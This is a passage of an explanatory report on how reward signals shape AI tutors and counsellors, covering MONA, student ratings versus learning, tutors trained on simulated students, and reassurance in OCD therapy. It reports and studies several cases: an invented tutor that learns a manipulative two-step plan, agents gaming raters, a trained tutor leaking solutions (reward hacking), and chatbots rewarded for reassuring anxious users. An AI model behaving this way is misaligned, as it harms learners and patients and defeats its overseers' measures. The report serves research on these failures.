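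The loan experiment later supported one of Ngo's warnings. He had said that an overseer who sees the outcome before approving the individual steps will reinforce each step of a successful manipulation. The hacking returned in much this way when the approval came from completed decisions.

### Predictors that learn from their own results

A developer who is short of teachers might use a learned prediction of the later result as the immediate score, such as a predicted exam mark or a statistical stand-in for a health effect that is still months away. If the developer keeps retraining the predictor on the system's own data, this becomes the same loop as YouTube's predictions of watch time. Such a loop can turn greedy choices into long-horizon training because, as Carroll and colleagues explain, it repeats the two steps of a standard algorithm called *policy iteration*. Retraining estimates how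 well each action turns out given how the current system behaves afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest estimate then produces a system that does at least as well on that measure, and the next round of retraining starts from this new system.

The loop can put together a plan, as in this invented example. A company scores its tutor by how many months each student is predicted to stay subscribed.

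| Session one | Session two | Months subscribed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notation | Keep teaching | 6 |
| Standard notation | Warn against other tutors | 4 |
| Private shorthand | Keep teaching | 5 |
| Private shorthand | Warn against other tutors | 12 |

At first the tutor nearly always keeps teaching in session two, apart from a few random trials of warning students against other tutors. The predictor therefore estimates that students stay about 6 months if taught standard notation in session one and about 5 if taught the shorthand, so the tutor uses standard notation. But the few students who learned the shorthand stay for 12 months if they get the warning, so the next version of the tutor warns students who know the shorthand. The company then retrains the predictor on data from this version. The new predictor estimates 12 months for teaching shorthand in session one, and the tutor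 starts teaching it to everyone. After two rounds the tutor has learned a two-step manipulation, even though every choice was greedy.

A teacher who scores session one by imagining how she would continue the course herself would score the shorthand at 5 months in every round, because she would never issue the warning. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the long-term value of continuing as an expert would, MONA earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. In effect, MONA makes one round of improvement on the expert. Retraining a predictor on the system's own results adds more rounds, and each takes the system further from anything the expert would do.

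So a developer who wants to stay close to MONA should train the predictor on courses taught by people and not update it with the tutor's own results. But the predictor then becomes less reliable as the tutor's lessons start to differ from the lessons it was trained on.

### Where the overseer's judgement runs out

MONA leaves the system with an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still gain by convincing a human rater that its current action will turn out well. If the rater is a teacher reading a transcript, the tutor has to mislead an expert who was not part of the conversation. If the rater is the student, the reply that teaches can also change how the student judges it, which leaves room for the manipulation within a single exchange that Williams and colleagues found.

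Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. A tutor that withholds an answer should tell the student why. But if the student's approval depends on the explanation, training reinforces whatever explanation persuades the student, whether or not it is true.

The developer also has to decide how much counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. In tutoring, a single reply is quick to check but may not show whether a hint was well timed. A whole session shows more of the teaching but gives the AI more room to carry out a scheme within what MONA would treat as a single action.

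Even an honest and careful expert will miss some good ideas. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it, since no overseer would have seen its value in advance. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. But if a baffling lesson raises exam scores, the tutor may have found either a better way to teach or a way to game the exam. A teacher who can't follow the lesson can't tell which, and a tutor trained with MONA would learn neither.

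In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not think this trade-off was worthwhile for the systems of the time. They recommended trying better monitoring first, and using MONA where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. The method still gives a tutor some room to surpass its overseer, since the teacher only has to recognise a good reply, not think of it herself.

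## Do students rate highly the teaching that helps them learn?

Paying an expert to judge every lesson is expensive, whereas collecting students' ratings costs a developer almost nothing. The tutoring example, in which the student rated the hint low and the answer high, was invented, so it isn't evidence of how real students rate teaching. For decades, universities have asked students to rate their teachers, and in a few cases researchers have compared the ratings with what the students learned.

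### A lecture that felt better

The cleanest comparison comes from introductory physics at Harvard. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly split 149 students into two groups for two classes late in the term. One group had an active class on static equilibrium while the other had a lecture, and the groups swapped for the next topic, fluids. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. In the lecture, the instructor solved the same problems while students filled in the answers. Both classes used the same slides, handouts and solutions. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a twelve-question test written by someone who had not seen the class materials.

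Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, enough to lift an average student to about the 68th percentile. But their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the lecturer's teaching more highly and were keener to have all their physics classes taught as lectures. A developer who trained an AI tutor on these ratings would have trained it to lecture.

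Students took the test minutes after the class, so it didn't measure how much they remembered months later. A reader of one statistics blog calculated that the gain was about one more correct answer for every twelve questions. Students also felt they learned less from active teaching in the survey data behind *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, where 77% of those in courses with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. These students were not randomly assigned, though, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

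### Good ratings and worse results later

At the United States Air Force Academy, the registrar randomly assigns students to professors for required courses, and everyone taking a course sits the same exam. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records on 10,534 students to track how they did after introductory calculus. Each professor marked one exam question for every student in the course, so a lenient professor could do little to raise their own students' marks. All the students, whatever their interests, then had to take further courses that built on calculus, including engineering.

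Carrell and West ranked the calculus professors by how well students said the professors had helped them learn, by their students' results in calculus, and by the same students' results in the later courses. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 that they are exactly reversed.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and results in calculus | 0.36 |
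| Ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh in calculus results. Senior professors' students tended to do worse in calculus but better in later courses. Carrell and West can only speculate about why. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have kept more strictly to the material it covered.

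These differences between professors were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in professor quality changed a student's results by about 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or later. In the full statistical model, the link between professors' effects on calculus results and their effects on later results was negative but not distinguishable from zero, so it is safer to conclude that success on the first exam did not carry over than that it did harm.

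Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace ratings with an exam. In the invented example, the exam score identified the hint as better teaching because the tutor had no shortcut, such as drilling likely questions. The calculus professors did have that shortcut. It may have raised their students' exam results, and the professors' ratings rose with those results. A reward based on later outcomes can correct this, but those outcomes may have to be measured in the next course.

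Across many universities, student ratings seem to be unrelated to learning more often than negatively related to it. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) pooled studies that compare sections of the same course and found no significant correlation between ratings and learning. Training a tutor on such ratings still pushes it toward whatever students like, whether or not that helps them learn.

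### Why ease feels like learning

The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) points out that students have to judge an instructor by their subjective experience of learning, which can be misleading. *Fluency*, the ease with which they take in information, is one thing that misleads them. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke smoothly or mumbled and avoided eye contact. Those who saw the smooth speaker expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

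The Harvard students seem to have judged their classes similarly. In follow-up interviews, 15 of 17 found the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. When the researchers accounted for how fluent students thought the instructor was, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured fluency by asking whether students agreed that the instructor was effective at teaching, which is close to asking them to rate the class again.

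Beginners may be the worst judges of how much they have learned. Among the Harvard students, the feeling of learning matched test scores better for those who knew more physics beforehand. The people who most need a tutor may therefore give it the least useful feedback.

The psychologist Robert Bjork calls an obstacle that slows practice down but improves later memory or skill a *desirable difficulty*. In a well-known type of experiment, people study six paintings by each of twelve artists. They see some artists' paintings grouped by artist and the others' mixed together. Mixing makes each style harder to pick up, but people then do better at recognising new paintings by those artists. Many still believe they learned more from the grouped paintings. In a review of such research, Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude that our intuitions about how to manage our own learning are unreliable.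 But a problem that a student has no means of solving may teach them nothing, so a tutor cannot improve its lessons just by making them unpleasant.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who uses active methods in his own teaching, reads the Harvard result differently in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they’re learning less!* (2023). He doubts that students take effort as a sign of poor learning. He finds it more plausible that struggling with problems shows them how much they don't know. If so, their sense of having learned less would be partly accurate and perhaps healthy. Either way, developers face much the same problem, because a tutor that gives students a realistic view of themselves could get lower ratings for it.

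### What happens when the AI is taken away

An AI tutor that gives students answers can raise their grades during practice but harm their learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to one of two maths tutors built on GPT‑4, or to neither. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had instructions designed to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of answers. During practice, grades rose by 48% with the ordinary version and by 127% with the guarded one. On a later exam taken without help, students who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had a tutor. The guarded version largely removed this harm but did not improve exam scores.

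Students who had used the ordinary version did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those who had used the guarded version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Denton and colleagues warn that people can get this false sense of competence when they use AI to get around a gap in their skills that they ultimately need to close. Neither ratings collected after practice nor the practice grades would have revealed the damage to students' learning.

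Two experiments from 2026 found similar losses in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin asked software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Scores varied with how developers used the assistant, and some who asked it to explain concepts learned well. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues gave people AI help with tasks such as mathematical reasoning and then withdrew it. After about ten minutes of help, people did worse alone and gave up more often than those who had worked without AI throughout.

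The loss of persistence could make ratings less reliable over time. If students who are used to getting answers give up sooner, they may also rate hints lower, and training on those ratings would make a tutor even less likely to offer them. This would be a simple example of a system changing the people who rate it, but nobody has tested it with a tutor in training.

### When harder lessons please students

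Some students like teaching that makes them work. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a close copy of the Harvard experiment with 146 medical students. The active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56, the same amount by which that feeling had fallen at Harvard. These students had already met team-based learning in their first year, and they spent only a minute or two on each question before the instructor explained the answer. Both differences from the Harvard experiment could have made the effort more agreeable, but the study was not designed to test either.

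Familiarity may also matter within a single course. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers says that overall evaluations went up in every Harvard course his team converted to active learning. Students who dislike the first active class may value the method by the end of term, and a later rating would then correct the early mistake. The Air Force ratings suggest a limit to this, because students rated whole courses and still favoured professors who were worse for their long-term learning.

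Students do not always learn more from active teaching. *Investigating the Intensity and Integration of Active Learning and Lecture* reports findings that students may learn more from lecture alone than from activity alone, and that alternating the two may work better than lecture alone. This suggests that students who prefer some explanation are sometimes right about what helps them learn.

The most direct evidence about AI tutors comes from an experiment in November 2026. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the fencing around a field. Everyone attempted three practice problems. After each attempt, they received one of four kinds of feedback: the correct answer, a standard explanation, that explanation plus a language model's account of their mistake, or a chat with an AI tutor. The tutor withheld the answer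 and asked smaller questions until the person found it or the tutor had replied six times. Participants rated the session before taking a final test.

| Feedback after each attempt | Minutes spent | "Feedback was helpful" (1 to 6) | "Session was frustrating" (1 to 6) | Score on harder versions of the practice problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 | 4.18 | 3.13 | 41% |
| Standard explanation | 6.8 | 4.43 | 3.23 | 48% |
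| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 4.77 | 3.05 | 42% |
| Questions from the tutor | 13.3 | 5.03 | 2.53 | 54% |

The questioning took nearly twice as long as the explanations, as Asher and colleagues had predicted. They had also expected it to feel more burdensome and teach no more, but people found it more interesting and less frustrating, and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the skills they had practised. A developer who used these ratings to choose among the four kinds of feedback would have picked the one whose users scored highest.

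The ratings would have been less useful without the questioning tutor. The personalised explanation was the next most popular, but people who received it scored about the same as those who saw only the correct answer. The learning advantage of the questioning was modest and only just statistically significant, and it disappeared on problems that went beyond the practised skills. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would have learned as much by spending the extra six minutes on more practice.

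One possible reason the extra work did not annoy people is that the tutor guided them to a correct answer after 64% of their errors. Those who corrected more of their errors reported less frustration and more interest. At Harvard, by contrast, 10 of the 17 students interviewed worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. People may not mind struggling if they succeed in the end, and Gelman's suggestion of finishing an active class with some straightforward drills rests on a similar idea.

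The high rating has two other possible explanations. The experiment compared the tutor only with other ways of telling people about a mistake, and nobody was offered a smooth lecture or a ready answer before trying a problem. The tutor was also warm and full of praise, and Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its questions. If praise accounts for part of the high rating, a developer who trained a tutor on that rating might get more praise and less questioning.

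### Telling students why it is hard

A teacher can warn students that useful effort may feel like failure. Near the start of another physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the evidence for active learning and on how misleading fluency can be. Deslauriers and colleagues report that, at the end of term, 75% of students said the talk had made them feel more favourable towards active learning in class, and over 65% said their view of its effectiveness had improved a lot during the term. Students were reporting their own attitudes, and there was no comparison class that went without the talk. The results do not show that students became better at judging which lessons had taught them something.

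Laboratory research on memory gives some reason for doubt. People tend to expect to remember words better when the words are in larger type. In recent experiments, neither explaining how memory works nor giving people feedback on their predictions corrected this belief. It did weaken over repeated rounds of study and testing when people also had a more reliable clue to what they would remember.

Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend an early exam, so that students can see how much they have learned. This may be the more important half of the advice for an AI tutor. A tutor rewarded for high ratings could learn to tell students that effort is good for them whether or not an exercise teaches anything, and a student who believed it would rate a useless exercise highly. A test gives the student some evidence independent of what the tutor says about the lesson, if someone else sets the questions.

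## What happens when AI tutors are trained on learning gains?

A developer can also use the test as a training reward if someone else sets the questions. Doing this with people is expensive, because a tutor may need thousands of practice lessons, each with a student and a test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only 15 optimised how the tutor teaches, and only 10 measured whether people learned. Researchers often train tutors with a *simulated student*, a second language model that plays the learner.

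### Rewarding the next correct answer

The shortest of these rewards looks ahead to the student's next answer. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, gave each possible reply from a maths tutor the score

s = λy + (1 − λ)r

where y is the predicted probability that the student will answer the tutor's next question correctly, and r is a grade for teaching quality, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They set the weight λ to 0.5, so the two counted equally. The prediction came from a model that estimates what a student knows from the conversation so far. The grade came from GPT‑4o, which checked such things as whether the reply was accurate, found the student's mistake and withheld the final answer.

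The researchers collected four candidate replies at each point in a set of existing maths dialogues, one from the original human tutor and three from language models. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then compared the model's replies with those from other sources.

| Source of the reply | Predicted chance that the next answer is correct | Teaching grade (1 to 10) |
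|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| Small model trained to imitate the human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| GPT‑4o, given the grading criteria | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Small model trained on the combined score | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Imitation did badly here partly because the model was imitating crowd workers playing the role of tutors, who often just told the student to try again. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about expert teachers.

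The trained tutor raised the predicted chance mainly by asking easier, more concrete questions. In one dialogue, a student is working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half-dozen. The human tutor reminds the student that the strawberries cost money and asks them to try again, which gives a predicted chance of 0.33. GPT‑4o works out the profit on a half-dozen and asks for the total, which gives 0.59. The trained tutor asks for the cost of a half-dozen and adds, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" This gives a predicted chance of 0.84.

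Many good tutors break a problem into manageable steps. But the student can divide 50 by 2 without seeing why that step matters, and a tutor could push y close to 1 by asking only questions that easy. Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching grade partly to discourage such oversimplification. The reward also doesn't count what the student later learns from a question they get wrong now, because it covers only the next answer.

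The figure of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same predictor supplied both the training reward and the final score. Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they ranked the trained tutor's replies first, but their rankings hardly agreed with each other (the correlation was 0.06, where 1 is complete agreement). GPT‑3.5, an older model, simulated the students in the dialogues. Scarlatos and colleagues name the lack of real students as the main limitation of their work.

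### Rewarding a solved problem

A tutor can look further ahead if its reward arrives when the conversation ends. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a small language model tutor a simulated student through difficult maths problems, for up to 16 turns. The student could solve about a quarter of the problems alone. After each conversation it attempted the same problem eight times, and the share of correct attempts was its solve rate. The whole conversation then received one reward:

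reward = solve rate + λ(A − 1)

A is 1 if every judge accepts the teaching and 0 if any rejects it, and λ is the size of the penalty for a rejected conversation. The judges were also language models, and they checked for leaked answers and an unhelpful style, such as talking too much. Training gave every reply in a conversation equal credit for the result.

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor leaked the solution |
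|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, because the reward outweighed its instructions never to reveal the answer.

This is reward hacking of an outcome reward. The solve rate was supposed to measure whether the student could now solve the problem. But the student took the test with the whole conversation in front of it, so it could score as well by copying the answer as by understanding it. The tutor also had the test question from the start, because it was the problem they were discussing. The calculus professors at the Air Force Academy were in a similar but milder position, since they saw the exam in advance.

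A deeper problem with using a language model as the student is that the conversation does not change the model. If the researchers removed the transcript, the student would be no more able than before. The solve rate therefore measures how useful the transcript is to a student who can reread it. People can do much worse without help than with it, as Bastani and colleagues found when students who had practised with GPT‑4 sat an exam without it.

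A longer horizon could not have prevented the leaks, because the tutor can reveal a solution in its first reply and nothing that happens before the test lowers its reward for doing so. The penalty works by changing what the reward measures, so that a leak increases the reward only if it raises the solve rate by more than λ. Suppose honest teaching would give a solve rate of 0.3 and a leak would give 1. With λ at 0.5, the reward for leaking is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still higher than 0.3. With λ at 1.5, it is −0.5, which is lower than the reward for any conversation the judges accept, even one after which the student solves nothing.

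At that setting, conversations must first pass the judges, and the solve rate only ranks those that do. Including the solve rate in the reward still helps. When the researchers rewarded the tutor for the judges' approval alone, the solve rate rose by just 7.6 points. But the method now depends on how well the judges recognise teaching, much as MONA depends on its overseer.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. The table can't show whether there is a similar trade-off between learning and good teaching, because part of the 36.2-point gain came from copying. The smaller gain at λ = 1.5 may represent more learning than the larger gain, less, or the same amount.

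Even the paper's example of good guidance contains a wrong answer, which shows how hard guidance is to judge. The problem is to find what the squaring key would have given when a student pressed the square-root key by mistake and got 9. The tutor says the answer is 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and congratulates the student for working it out. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561.

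### How far can a simulated student stand in for a real one?

A training run in that experiment used roughly 16,000 simulated conversations and cost about $400. No school could give a tutor that much practice with real students at that price. But a tutor will learn to exploit whatever is unrealistic about the simulated student. Adak and colleagues list several ways simulation can make a tutor look better than it is. The simulated student may only appear confused, know more than it is supposed to, or learn in a way that people don't, and the model judging the lesson may have the same biases as the student.

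*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to simulate students more realistically by separating what a student knows from how the student behaves. The program maps the knowledge needed for a problem, records which parts the student has mastered, and assigns traits such as perseverance and attention. It uses these to select the student's next action, such as making a partial attempt or drifting off topic, and then writes the reply. Experts who saw replies from real and simulated students told them apart 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The program therefore imitates single replies well, but this test did not measure whether a hint would change the simulated student as it would change a child.

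PEARL also tracks the student's mastery during the lesson, but it rewards the tutor based on a judge's scores for eight aspects of teaching, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support. Training on these scores raised the average from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100. It also lengthened the average conversation from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, because the reward did not yet account for the student's time. The researchers then improved how they combined the scores and added a penalty for extra rounds, which reduced the average length to 6.9 rounds and raised the average score to 92.9.

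The trained tutor also did better than the original model with two other simulated students, though the improvement was again measured by a judge's scores. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model about two-thirds of the time, but they preferred two general-purpose models, GPT‑5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to the trained tutor.

A second approach starts from records of real learners. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people, who were chess players, English learners or maths students. They scored each simulator on *fidelity* (how closely its answers matched the person's own) and *responsiveness* (how often it moved to the correct answer after guidance). In chess, the simulators predicted a player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT‑5.4 imitating the same person. In maths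 the advantage was much smaller, 64% to 61%.

The responsiveness scores were higher still, at 91% in chess compared with 72% for GPT‑5.4, but they don't show that the simulated players learn like real ones. A language model wrote the chess guidance after the games, so the players never saw it and nobody knows how many would have followed it. A simulator that followed every correct hint would score 100%. Yang and colleagues want responsiveness because a simulated student that ignores all guidance gives the tutor nothing to learn from. But if the simulated student is too easy to teach, the tutor will be rewarded for explanations that would confuse a real beginner.

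The researchers then used simulated players to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a bad move, the simulated player chose again, and a chess engine measured how much better the new move was. Competitive players then checked the tutors' comments for misleading errors.

| Reward used to train the tutor | Comments without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 |
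| Improvement by a GPT‑5.4 student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| Improvement by a StudentSim student, plus two further scores | 90.5% | 3.31 |

Training with the GPT‑5.4 student seems to have made the tutor less accurate, though it differed from the untrained tutor on only three of the 74 ratings. The StudentSim tutor was clearly better, but it was also trained on two further scores. One penalised comments that misdescribed the board, which trains accuracy directly, and the other rewarded the intended teaching style. Yang and colleagues credit the simulator for the whole improvement, arguing that they could build these scores only because they had access to its internal workings. The experiment doesn't show how much a more faithful simulated student would have improved the tutor without the extra scores.

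Few developers have tested a tutor on simulated students, then on real ones, and reported both results. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for a chatbot, based on the subject and topic. A language model scored each conversation, and the program was rewarded for higher scores. With simulated students, the program averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the company's existing instructions. In a live trial with 359 Dutch high school students, there was no real difference: the program averaged 0.565 and the existing instructions 0.569.

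The researchers deliberately gave the live version much less training in simulation, so the change of students may not explain the whole drop. The program at first favoured instructions that have the student explain the topic to the tutor. After learning from real conversations, it came to favour a coaching style that gives step-by-step help and opens every reply with praise or acknowledgement. Students' accuracy on later exercises was not significantly higher after conversations that scored well, so the trial doesn't show which style taught them more.

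### Five months with real students

The best evidence of learning comes from a system that adjusted the difficulty of exercises but didn't change how the tutor talked to students. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this system in a Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, with instructions to withhold answers until the student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to exercises in a fixed order, from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, a planner chose the difficulty of each exercise.

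The planner estimates each student's starting level, how far they could progress in the module, and how fast they learn. After each exercise, it updates these estimates using signs such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's questions to the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does counts for more than asking for the answer. The planner then simulates many possible sequences of exercises, picks the one with the best predicted performance, and sets only its first exercise. It plans again once the student has solved that exercise.

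This means the planner plans several exercises ahead, a much shorter span than the course. Its reward is also a forecast, made by a model of learning that the researchers had adjusted using an earlier pilot. The final exam was an independent check because its results never affected the planner's choices for these students, so the planner could not learn tricks for passing it.

Students took that exam in person, on paper and without any device. The researchers analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or followed a version of the programme that was not comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. Students with the planner scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.28 standard deviations.

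Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues say the average gain equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. That conversion assumes students normally advance by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year, a rate taken from other school systems and other skills.

The planner had little room to manipulate students because it could only choose among four levels of exercise difficulty, and every student had to complete some medium, hard and very hard exercises in each module. It couldn't flatter students, reveal a solution or warn them against other tutors. A developer who let the same planner control the chatbot's replies might get larger gains, but the planner could then use all the shortcuts found in the simulated experiments.

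Students with the planner completed about as many exercises as the others, but they spent longer on the platform, made more attempts and asked the chatbot better questions. In a statistical analysis, the extra time or the extra attempts could account for essentially the whole gain. The researchers did not assign engagement at random, so they do not treat this as proof that greater engagement caused the better results.

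Students spent more time on the platform and also learned more. A company that trains for retention maximises time on the platform, but this planner was not rewarded for it. It set exercises predicted to improve the student's performance, and longer sessions followed. A planner rewarded for minutes spent could have lengthened sessions with needlessly slow exercises, and only the exam would have shown whether students had learned more.

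### What the learning measures leave out

The Taipei trial is unusual in following a tutoring system through to a measured result. Adak and colleagues checked 88 studies for four features: estimating what the learner knows, using that estimate to choose what to do, following an explicit teaching strategy, and measuring some later result. Nine studies had all four. A study could qualify without training the tutor or using the result to improve its next choice, and the result could be success on a task instead of learning. The count shows a gap in the field, but the other 79 studies are not all failures, since many had narrower aims, such as testing a simulated student.

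Only one of the 88 studies met the reviewers' standard for testing whether learning lasts or carries over to new material. None of the training experiments described here reports a test weeks or months after the tutoring ended. The Taipei exam covered some material that students had first studied months earlier, which is better than a quiz straight after a lesson, but the study doesn't report whether the students could still program the following year.

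These experiments did not measure dependence either. The Taipei students could write Python on paper without the chatbot, so they had not simply let it do the work for them. But the planner had chosen the difficulty of their exercises for five months, and nobody tested whether they could plan their own practice when learning another programming language. In the simulated maths lessons, a tutor could earn the full reward even if its student needed its help again with every new problem.

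No one followed up on whether students came to like the subject, either. In Taipei, time and attempts aren't reliable measures of interest, because the course also led to a government-endorsed certificate that students could use in college applications. A student could have worked hard for the certificate without wanting to keep programming.

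## What can a client's rating of a therapy session show?

The developer of a maths tutor can give students an exam, but therapists have no close equivalent. They find out whether treatment worked mainly by asking people about their symptoms, sometimes months later. In the meantime, many give the client a short form about how the session went. A company training an AI counsellor would be tempted to use these forms as a reward, since they are inexpensive and provide immediate answers, but it isn't obvious what a good session should feel like. One of the best-supported treatments for anxiety, for example, has people do what frightens them.

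### Facing a fear without checking

In exposure therapy, a client repeatedly faces something they fear in a setting where the real danger is low. The client and therapist usually begin by ranking feared situations. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* gives an example ranking for someone with social anxiety, from meeting two or three friends up to giving a public talk.

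People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive fears and feel driven to relieve them through rituals such as washing or checking. The second part of their treatment is response prevention, in which they face the fear and then don't perform the ritual. Jacoby and Abramowitz (2016), in *Inhibitory learning approaches to exposure therapy*, describe a woman who fears that she has hit a pedestrian without noticing. She practises driving through crowded streets and then has to live with the doubt, without going back to inspect the roadside or searching the local news for an accident.

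Jacoby and Abramowitz call this the most effective psychological treatment for OCD. In one analysis they cite, 69% of patients had a clinically significant improvement. But 14% to 31% of patients do not respond, and up to 50–60% of responders later relapse at least partly.

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot that evening whether she could have hit someone without feeling it. The obvious way to be kind is to tell her she would have noticed. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, such a reply makes the threat seem smaller and shifts some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. Her anxiety falls temporarily, but she never learns that she could have safely left the question alone, so the disorder persists. The people with OCD and health anxiety interviewed for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* described reassurance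 as hard to resist and time-consuming. Relief also makes a person more likely to ask again, and *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* notes that many people come to doubt the answer and want another.

The relief reinforces the woman's asking, and if the chatbot is trained on immediate feedback, her thumbs-up would also reinforce its reassurance. A husband who has answered the same question twenty times will eventually refuse or lose his temper, but a chatbot can keep answering all night. This is an inference from research on reassurance between people, and a trial with chatbots could prove it wrong.

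### Does fear have to fall during the session?

Therapists long treated a drop in fear as the sign that exposure therapy was working. They told clients that their anxiety would fall if they stayed in the feared situation, and they ended the exercise when it did. If they were right, a developer could simply reward an AI therapist for sessions that end calmly.

*Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) gives a different account, called *inhibitory learning*. Someone who is afraid of catching a disease from doorknobs keeps the link between doorknobs and disease, but learns a second, competing link between touching a doorknob and nothing happening. The old fear can return with time, in a new place, or after an unrelated shock such as a car accident.

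On this account, surprise drives the learning. In a simplified version of a standard equation, the change in a person's expectation is

ΔV = α(λ − V)

where V is how likely they thought the feared event was, λ is what happened (100 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) and α is their learning rate. Say the woman thinks it 80% likely that the police will phone by morning, and they don't. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate falls by 40 points. If her therapist had first talked her down to 20%, the same night would have lowered it by only 10. She would end with the lower figure, 10% instead of 40%, but most of the drop would rest on what the therapist told her and little on anything she had experienced. For this reason, Craske and colleagues moved their discussions of how likely or how bad the feared event is until after the exposure.

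They cite several studies in which the drop in fear during exposure did not predict how afraid people were at follow-up. In *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders*, Pittig, Heinig and colleagues (2023) tested the role of surprise using records of 8,484 exposure exercises. Patients wrote down what they feared would happen and how likely it was, then rated whether it had happened and how likely it would be next time. Among the 605 patients with outcome data, a big gap between what they expected and what happened did not by itself predict recovery. Patients did better when they lowered their predictions, and when they lowered them by more relative to the size of the gap.

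The evidence on falling fear is mixed. Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, had 110 patients rate their distress every three minutes during a 45-minute exposure. Those whose distress fell further in the first exposure showed more improvement in symptoms after 20 sessions. Remission was related instead to how the distress compared with what the patient had expected. The researchers measured both outcomes soon after the exposures, so the results don't show whether patients later relapsed.

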